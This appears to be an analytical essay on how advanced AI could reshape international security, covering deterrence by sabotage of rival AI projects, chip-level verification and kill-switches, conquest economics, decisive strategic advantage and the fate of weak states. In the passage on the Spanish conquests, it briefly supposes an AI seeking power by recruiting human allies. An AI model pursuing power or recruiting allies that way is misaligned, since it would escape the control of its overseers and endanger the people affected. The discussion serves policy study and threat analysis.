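In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that rivals could restrain each other without trust. If one state sought dominance through AI, the others could sabotage its project. They might begin by spying and covertly disrupting model training, then launch cyberattacks on power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. Because each state would know this, none would have much reason to seek dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

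One objection is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a dangerous AI project may look like an ordinary one. Governments would have to judge from doubtful evidence when to act, and might act too early or too late. Hendrycks and other defenders of the idea reply that nuclear deterrence also worked without exact red lines, and that states could watch for one especially dangerous step, handing AI research over to AI systems. But laboratories already rely heavily on AI to write their code, so they are likely to take that step gradually, and a rival may not notice when they have gone too far.

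Another objection is that sabotage might not work. A company that has copied its model to several places could resume after an attack, and Rendall and colleagues report disagreement about whether cyberattacks would be enough. Bombing data centres would do more damage but could start a nuclear war. A threat to start a war over a computer program is also less believable than a threat to answer a nuclear attack, though defenders can point out that the United States ran a serious risk of war over missiles in Cuba, and that even a delay might give governments time to negotiate.

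Measures that protect a state's AI projects from sabotage would also weaken deterrence that depends on the threat of sabotage. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that states could discourage attacks by hardening or hiding their AI facilities. If both sides did this successfully, neither could stop the other's project, and each might take the other's new bunkers as a sign that it planned to seek dominance.

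### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Much of the fear of losing the race depends on what AI could do to nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make nuclear powers vulnerable to conquest. It would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's weapons or an almost perfect defence against any that survived.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions, so even a very intelligent system would struggle to estimate its chance of success. The other side could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move its launchers by coin toss, which no intelligence can predict. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that countries worried about their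 submarines could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies can't reach them.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely, because a state that lost faith in its missiles could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. He concludes that even a country with a vastly larger economy could not safely invade North Korea. He makes an exception for an AI that could control the minds of enemy leaders, but says such an AI would create bigger problems than nuclear strategy.

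Other writers, including Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks, fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missiles or make missile defence much better. Rendall and colleagues think it is hard to say what a superintelligence could not do, and compare people who speculate about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it gives no reason to think a disarming strike is likely. Fearon's point about testing seems stronger, because a leader would be risking the country's cities on an untested plan. That risk would deter a strike on Russia or China more than one on a state with only a few dozen warheads, which has fewer weapons to hide and less money for decoys.

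Fearon's countermeasures also take time and carry dangers. Bombs hidden in foreign cities could go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands. Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thought its weapons were about to become useless might still use them first in a crisis.

### Proposals for restraint

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for states to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Such an agreement would address the danger of losing control of AI more directly than the fear of falling behind, because rivals could still fear what a state's people might do with the AI they control.

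Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share safety methods even without a treaty, because no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But some safety methods may also make a model more useful, so governments may hesitate to share all of them.

Agreements that limit AI itself need a way to detect cheating. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a secure processor to each advanced chip. It could report how the owner was using the chip without revealing business secrets, or block computations that broke agreed rules. States could use it to limit the size of models, or give each other the power to switch off much of their computing. Aarne and Petrie compare such a veto to a less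 explosive version of deterrence by sabotage, since a state that was falling behind could use it to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

Rival governments would first have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing it jointly, or fitting two processors, one from each side, that must agree before the chip works. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one chip from a batch of a thousand tampered ones. Better algorithms could still make models more powerful on the same chips, and states would still have to look for chips made in secret.

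The hardest problem may be deciding what to guarantee. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a promise not to get too far ahead from a promise not to threaten other states' independence, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents. A leading state would prefer the second, which lets it keep its lead. A state that is behind has reason to insist on the first while it still has some bargaining power, because later it might face a much stronger state, protected only by an old promise. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Hatz cites research that attributes the rejection to a belief that the plan would preserve American dominance.

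## Whether AI would make self-help lethal for the weak

Most countries have neither leading AI laboratories nor factories that can make the chips those laboratories need, so they would have little say in a bargain between Washington and Beijing. Weak states have survived so far because strong ones competed with each other, found occupation expensive, wanted the population alive, feared retaliation, followed some rules or had no interest in them. Advanced AI could affect all six restraints, strengthening some and weakening others.

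### When conquest pays

Suppose a strong state cares only about gain. It should attack a weak one if

pB > W + O + R

Here *p* is its chance of winning, *B* is the value of the country it would conquer, *W* is the cost of the war, *O* is the cost of the occupation and *R* is the cost of outside reaction, such as sanctions. All the numbers below are invented.

| Situation | pB | W | O | R | Gain or loss |
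|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advanced AI | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 40 | 50 | 30 | −30 |
| AI makes war and occupation cheaper | 90 | 20 | 15 | 30 | +25 |
| War and occupation are cheaper, but outsiders react twice as strongly | 90 | 20 | 15 | 60 | −5 |
| War and occupation are cheaper, but people's work has lost its value | 0.9 × 60 = 54 | 20 | 15 | 30 | −11 |

Before advanced AI, the war and the occupation together cost as much as the attacker could expect to gain, so any outside reaction made conquest a loss. Once AI makes the war and the occupation cheaper, the reaction must cost the attacker more than 55 to deter the conquest.

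In the last row, 60 of the original 100 came from land and minerals and 40 from the inhabitants' work and taxes. If machines do the work instead, conquest turns from a gain into a loss of 11. But the conqueror also no longer has a reason to keep the inhabitants alive, since they earn it nothing and controlling them costs 15. If it could drive them out or kill them at no further cost, it would gain 4. The inhabitants' safety would then depend almost entirely on how much more strongly outsiders reacted to mass killing than to conquest.

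The formula leaves out indirect control. If the strong state could get 40 of the 100 through threats that cost it only 5, it would gain 35, more than the 25 it gets from conquest at the lower cost. AI could also lower the cost of threats, so conquest need not become more common when its cost falls.

### Winning the war and holding the country

New technology has made conquest easier before. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, mentions steamships and quinine, which extended the reach of European armies in the nineteenth century. Between 1817 and 1836, disease killed nearly half of the British soldiers in Sierra Leone in an average year. Later in the century, quinine kept many more soldiers alive, steamboats carried guns up the rivers, and Europeans conquered most of Africa within a few decades.

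There is already evidence that AI can let armies fight with fewer people. *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026) reports that an American targeting team of 20 people using the Maven system matched, in tests, the 2,000-person team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In February 2026 Maven helped planners choose more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. That April the Ukrainian army captured a Russian position using only unmanned vehicles, which Späth calls a first in military history.

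But the hard part of the Iraq war was occupying the country, not finding and hitting targets. Fewer than 150 American soldiers had died there when President Bush declared an end to major combat in May 2003, and more than 4,000 died afterwards. A common rule of thumb for occupations is 20 soldiers or police for every thousand inhabitants, or 100,000 for a country of 5 million people. AI would have to replace many of those soldiers and police to make occupation easy.

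Surveillance is the most likely way AI would do this. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers, in a country of 16 million. With AI, a state can monitor calls, read messages and recognise faces using far fewer people. Replacing soldiers with machines would also remove the risk that soldiers refuse orders, and would avoid deaths that voters mourn. The United States decided to leave Somalia soon after 18 of its soldiers died in Mogadishu in October 1993. Some of the security experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared that AI would make war politically easier in this way and make "riskless warfare" normal.

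The evidence from Gaza suggests otherwise. Israel watches this small territory closely, yet in October 2023 Hamas used cheap drones to disable cameras and remote-controlled guns on the border fence before its fighters crossed. Späth writes that AI systems helped the Israeli army produce around 100 targets a day, when it had previously produced 50 a year. Two years of war killed tens of thousands of people in Gaza, but Hamas still controlled part of the territory. Surveillance and rapid targeting made destruction easier, but they did not give Israel an easy way to govern a hostile population.

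More capable systems might do better, particularly if robots could patrol streets and search houses. For now, AI seems more likely to reduce *W* than *O*. A government could still start a war because it wrongly expected the occupation to be easy as well.

### What a population is worth

Automation would reduce the value of conquering some countries much more than others. A conqueror of Luxembourg would get little except what its bankers and other workers produce, and might get nothing if AI did their jobs. The Democratic Republic of the Congo would still have its cobalt and copper. So automation probably puts weak states at most risk if they have valuable land or minerals, or a position that a stronger state wants for military reasons.

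In a few cases, automation could make a country more attractive to an invader. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but to keep the factories running, an invader would need the local engineers' cooperation and parts and maintenance from abroad. If AI could replace the engineers, they could no longer protect the island by threatening to stop work.

How much rulers need their own people also matters. A ruler with oil can pay his army without taxing many people, so he has less need to keep them healthy and content. Oil gave Equatorial Guinea one of the highest average incomes in Africa, but around 2010 roughly one child in ten there still died before age five. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it looks after its people well. The difference suggests that people are in less danger when they have some control over their government before it stops needing their work.

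### What the weak could do with AI

A state can be weak because it has few people or because it is poor, and AI would help mainly with the first problem. Späth argues that population and the size of an army now matter less than computing power and data. Singapore, which is rich and short of young people, could replace many soldiers with machines. Malawi has more than three times as many people but could not afford the computers.

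Poorer forces can afford drones. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. An occupying army would have to expect similar attacks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could help a resistance movement plan attacks, translate captured documents and repair its equipment, and the models' makers could not cut off the movement's access.

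But the cartels were fighting the Mexican state and each other. Kempkey and colleagues count 61 armed conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, the most since records began in 1946, and most of them were civil wars. AI may therefore help a weak government's rebels more than it helps the government against foreign armies. They also caution that human skill, not AI knowledge, is what has spread from war zones so far, and that their forecasts depend on weaker groups getting capable models.

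AI might also give weak states new ways to retaliate, but some of these would deter nobody. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how AI could lead to world domination, distinguishes capabilities that a state can reveal and still use from those that work only while they are secret. Nuclear weapons can deter because everyone knows about them. If Latvia announced that it could shut down Russian power stations through a flaw in their software, Russia would look for the flaw and repair it. Such attacks are also hard to confine to their targets. In 2017 Russian malware intended for Ukraine spread around the world, caused several billion dollars of damage and hit a Russian oil company.

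Biological weapons would frighten a strong state more. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects that AI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups. That would restore some of the equality that Hobbes saw in people's ability to kill one another, but it might not make weak states safer. A government would have to reveal its programme to deter anyone, and doing so might provoke an attack before the weapon was ready. An epidemic could also kill the people who started it. A strong state that feared such weapons would also have a new reason to control countries it had ignored.

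### Rivalry, rules and indifference

If the United States and China stay fairly close in AI, each will have reasons to keep weak states out of the other's control, and both may offer those states models and data centres on good terms. The rivalry between the two powers would then protect weak states about as much as it does now, and states caught between them would face about the same danger.

AI could affect rules by changing what outsiders know. In 2022 Russia claimed that Ukrainians had staged the killings in Bucha, but commercial satellite pictures showed bodies in the street while Russian troops still held the town. AI can search such pictures much faster than people can. It can also produce convincing fakes, which give governments that do not want to act an excuse to call the facts unclear. Rendall and colleagues mention the more hopeful possibility that advanced AI might help states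 make binding commitments. A strong state could then give a weak neighbour a more credible promise than the ones Ukraine received in 1994. Nobody has yet shown how a government could bind its successors in this way.

Rules protect weak states only if other states are willing to enforce them, and governments hesitate to punish a state they depend on. In 2015, the year after Russia seized Crimea, German energy companies joined a project to build another gas pipeline from Russia. A government whose hospitals and tax offices ran on AI from a conquering state would have a similar reason to protest only mildly.

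AI may weaken indifference more than any other restraint on great powers. A great power has no reason to take a place when the effort outweighs the benefit. If AI greatly reduced that effort, small benefits would become worth pursuing, and a great power might start to interfere in places its officials had never had time to think about. Most of this interference would probably stop well short of conquest, which would seldom be worthwhile for the same reason it seldom is now.

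### A decisive strategic advantage

So far, several strong states have been able to limit one another. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if one project got so far ahead in AI that no combination of others could resist it. He called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. A project could gain this advantage if its AI became good enough at AI research to improve itself, since the improved version would make the next advance sooner. A lead of a few months might then grow into an enormous one.

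Readers of the book argued about how large the lead would have to be. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group discussion, one comment considers a team with a billion-dollar budget that becomes 10,000 times more productive. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, pointed out that this team would have only a modest share of world output, and that after a thousandfold increase it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He concluded that only a very rapid change, especially one that took others by surprise, was likely to give it a decisive advantage. The United States would start from a much stronger position. It has about a quarter of the world economy, so if its output tripled while the rest of the world stood still, it would produce as much as all other countries combined.

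Faster research would also make a short lead more valuable. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up science tenfold, giving "a century of military science occurring every decade". A two-year lead would then equal twenty years of research at the old pace, roughly the difference between the biplanes of 1925 and the jets of 1945.

Some of the readers saw a precedent in the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men with better weapons defeated empires of millions. Others replied that the Spaniards benefited from disease and from many thousands of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI seeking power could find allies too. In Mexico, Tlaxcala had good reason to help Cortés against the Aztecs, who were its enemies, and it kept its own council and some privileges under Spanish rule, but it had helped to install a ruler that nobody in Mexico could balance.

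The closest modern case is the American monopoly of atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Some American officers later wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could catch up, but their presidents refused. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* quotes Eisenhower's objection that there were not enough bulldozers "to scrape the bodies off the streets". But for much of the monopoly the United States had only a handful of bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe. So the case shows restraint by a state with a big lead, but not by one that could win quickly at little risk.

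### From anarchy to hierarchy

Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* applies Mearsheimer's theory to AI and global hegemony. Mearsheimer thought only global hegemony would make a great power fully safe, but oceans and nuclear weapons made it unattainable. Rendall and colleagues cite Tinnirello for the claim that a decisive lead in AI could remove these obstacles and "take international relations from anarchy to hierarchy". The leading state would then have authority over the others, or at least the power to make them obey.

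*Book review: AI Safety and Security*, an early response posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that the argument in Tinnirello's chapter could apply to any highly destructive weapon. The objection is fair, because people made similar predictions about the atomic bomb, and the result was a stalemate between two superpowers. Unlike an atomic bomb, however, an AI might help its owner design better versions of it and stop rivals from building their own. Tinnirello's argument is strongest if an AI does both.

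If Tinnirello is right, balancing would no longer protect the weak. A coalition of fifty states would not help if their combined forces could not resist the leader. Weak states would have to act before the lead became decisive, and would mostly depend on other great powers to act for them. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies defensive realism to this problem. A state may race because it fears the winner could dominate it, but the same fear gives its rivals a reason to stop it by force. Balancing would then mean sabotage or preventive war, and a weak country such as Taiwan could suffer most of the damage.

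Structural realism would also no longer predict what happened to weak states, because Waltz's theory applies to states under anarchy. A world with one ruler would be a change *of* the system in his sense. How weak states were treated would depend on what the ruler wanted, which Waltz deliberately left out of his theory. After 1945, for example, Japan and Estonia were each controlled by a much stronger state. The United States rebuilt Japan, gave it a democratic constitution and ended the occupation in 1952. The Soviet Union deported more than 20,000 Estonians in a few days in March 1949 and ruled the country until 1991.

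The ruler would have less reason to hurt others for its own safety. In Mearsheimer's theory, great powers threaten their neighbours because they fear rivals, and a state that had defeated all its rivals would have little left to fear. Its main security concern would be to keep anyone else from building an AI as powerful as its own, which it might do through inspections while leaving most governments in place. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* redefines decisive strategic advantage so that the holder need only be able, and plausibly willing, to stop others from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. Under such a ruler, Portugal might lose the right to train large AI models but keep its parliament, courts and borders, though no other state could stop the ruler from taking those too.

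### Why a lead might not last

Many people doubt that any state will get so far ahead, partly because armies adopt new technology slowly. Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that having AI without being able to absorb it is like facing a feast when "your jaw is wired shut". American factories took about forty years to get half of their power from electric motors, partly because owners first had to redesign the buildings. Likewise, a state with a better weapon design still needs materials, production lines, tests and trained crews.

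Spies and imitators could also shorten a lead. The first Soviet atomic bomb, in 1949, was a close copy of an American one, largely because of spies in the American programme. AI developers have needed less espionage to imitate their rivals. Späth finds that open models have repeatedly caught up with the best ones within months, although companies are now trying harder to protect their work. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds that present methods would probably take months or years to go from human-level AI to something far beyond it, so several projects might get there at about the same time.

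These are good reasons to doubt that a decisive lead will appear overnight, but they weaken as progress accelerates. An imitator that stays six months behind is only slightly worse off when technology changes slowly. If research moves ten times as fast, those six months contain five years of progress at the old pace. AI could also speed up adoption by writing software, planning factories and training staff. The sceptics have a stronger case about physical things, because building an army of robots requires factories as well as a model, and rivals would see the factories going up.

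A lasting monopoly on very capable AI therefore seems possible, but less likely than at least two states having it. Even a brief lead could matter to a weak neighbour, since Russia took Crimea without being the world's strongest state.

### Dependence on foreign AI

Dependence is the most likely of the three harms, and in many countries it has begun. The chain of goods and services behind AI, which Späth calls a "stack", includes chips, electricity, data centres, models and skilled people. A country can usually replace its oil supplier, but several parts of the AI stack have only one or two suppliers. Späth concludes that no state except the United States and China could realistically secure all of these parts for itself. Other states can only choose whom to depend on and bargain over the terms.

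Even a state that controls an essential part of the stack may have to give way. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government held back a licence to export one of them to China. A country that produces no part of the stack will have even less to bargain with than the Netherlands had.

Foreign suppliers have at times withheld communications and intelligence that Ukraine relied on in wartime. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it over peace talks. Neither case was mainly about AI, but a government that used foreign AI to run its air defences, plan its budget and advise its ministers would be open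 to similar pressure. The supplier might also read its secrets or bias the advice undetected.

Weak states have some protection. They can buy from both American and Chinese suppliers while the two compete. They can also keep a downloaded model that is good enough for most purposes, and Späth thinks most countries do not need the best one. They would still need chips to run it, and would fall behind if new open models stopped appearing.

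Dependence can also bring large benefits. A country with few doctors may gain far more from good medical AI than it loses by having to vote with its supplier at the United Nations. The harm depends on what the supplier asks for and whether the country can refuse.

### Whether more states would die

If war became cheaper, some weak states would be in greater danger. The most vulnerable would be a small country with valuable minerals, a strong neighbour and no committed ally, particularly if its population were small enough for the neighbour to watch or expel. Altman found that attackers prefer thinly populated places, which suggests that weak states would first lose islands, mines and border districts rather than their whole territory.

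However, as weak states become more dependent on strong ones, strong states have less reason to annex them. A government that can shut down its neighbour's ports and banks can usually get what it wants without occupying the country. It still has reason to annex the neighbour if it wants the land itself, fears that the neighbour will change sides, or believes, as Putin does about Ukraine, that the country ought not to exist.

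A state might also lose most of its independence without an invasion. Fazal counts a state as dead only if it formally loses control of its foreign policy, so a thoroughly dependent state that kept its flag and its seat at the United Nations would still count as alive, though it might decide little for itself. It would be hard to tell when this had happened, because its ministers might believe they were still making the decisions.

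A return to the pre-1945 rate of state death seems unlikely as long as several great powers have advanced AI, though the risk is higher than it was. If one state had a decisive advantage, most governments would survive only with its permission. Self-help would no longer work for them, because neither their own forces nor their allies could keep them safe.

### Whether more people would be killed

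Self-help gives a state a reason to disarm people who threaten it, and sometimes to take land that would make it safer, but not to kill people who are no threat and have nothing it needs. If Luxembourg's inhabitants lost their economic value, they would have less protection, but another state would still need a motive to kill them. The Khmer Rouge killed in pursuit of a revolution, and Trotha went on destroying the Herero after he had defeated them, although officials who wanted Herero labour advised him against it.

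AI could make it easier for people with such motives to act. Perhaps 200,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and its organisers had to recruit, persuade or frighten them. A government with autonomous weapons and complete records of where everyone lived might need only a few hundred. Conscience seems to have been a weak safeguard. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Poland offered to excuse any of his roughly 500 men who felt unable to shoot Jewish civilians, and only about a dozen accepted at first. The need for many participants is probably a bigger obstacle than their reluctance, because a large operation takes time and others may hear of it.

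AI might also weaken a common motive for mass killing. Rendall and colleagues note that very rapid growth could largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. A state made rich by AI could easily do without the land and cattle of a people like the Herero. But many mass killers have wanted something that wealth does not supply, such as a country without a particular religion or people.

Fear could supply a motive that does come from self-help. If any small group with a good AI model could start a deadly epidemic, a strong state would have reason to fear people it could once safely ignore. It would usually do better to control laboratories and monitor what people were making than to kill whole populations, which would take a far larger operation and give the survivors strong reason to strike back. A frightened government might still resort to mass killing if it thought an attack was close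 and could not find the people planning it. The danger would be greatest for a group the government already hated, because officials would more readily believe the worst about that group.
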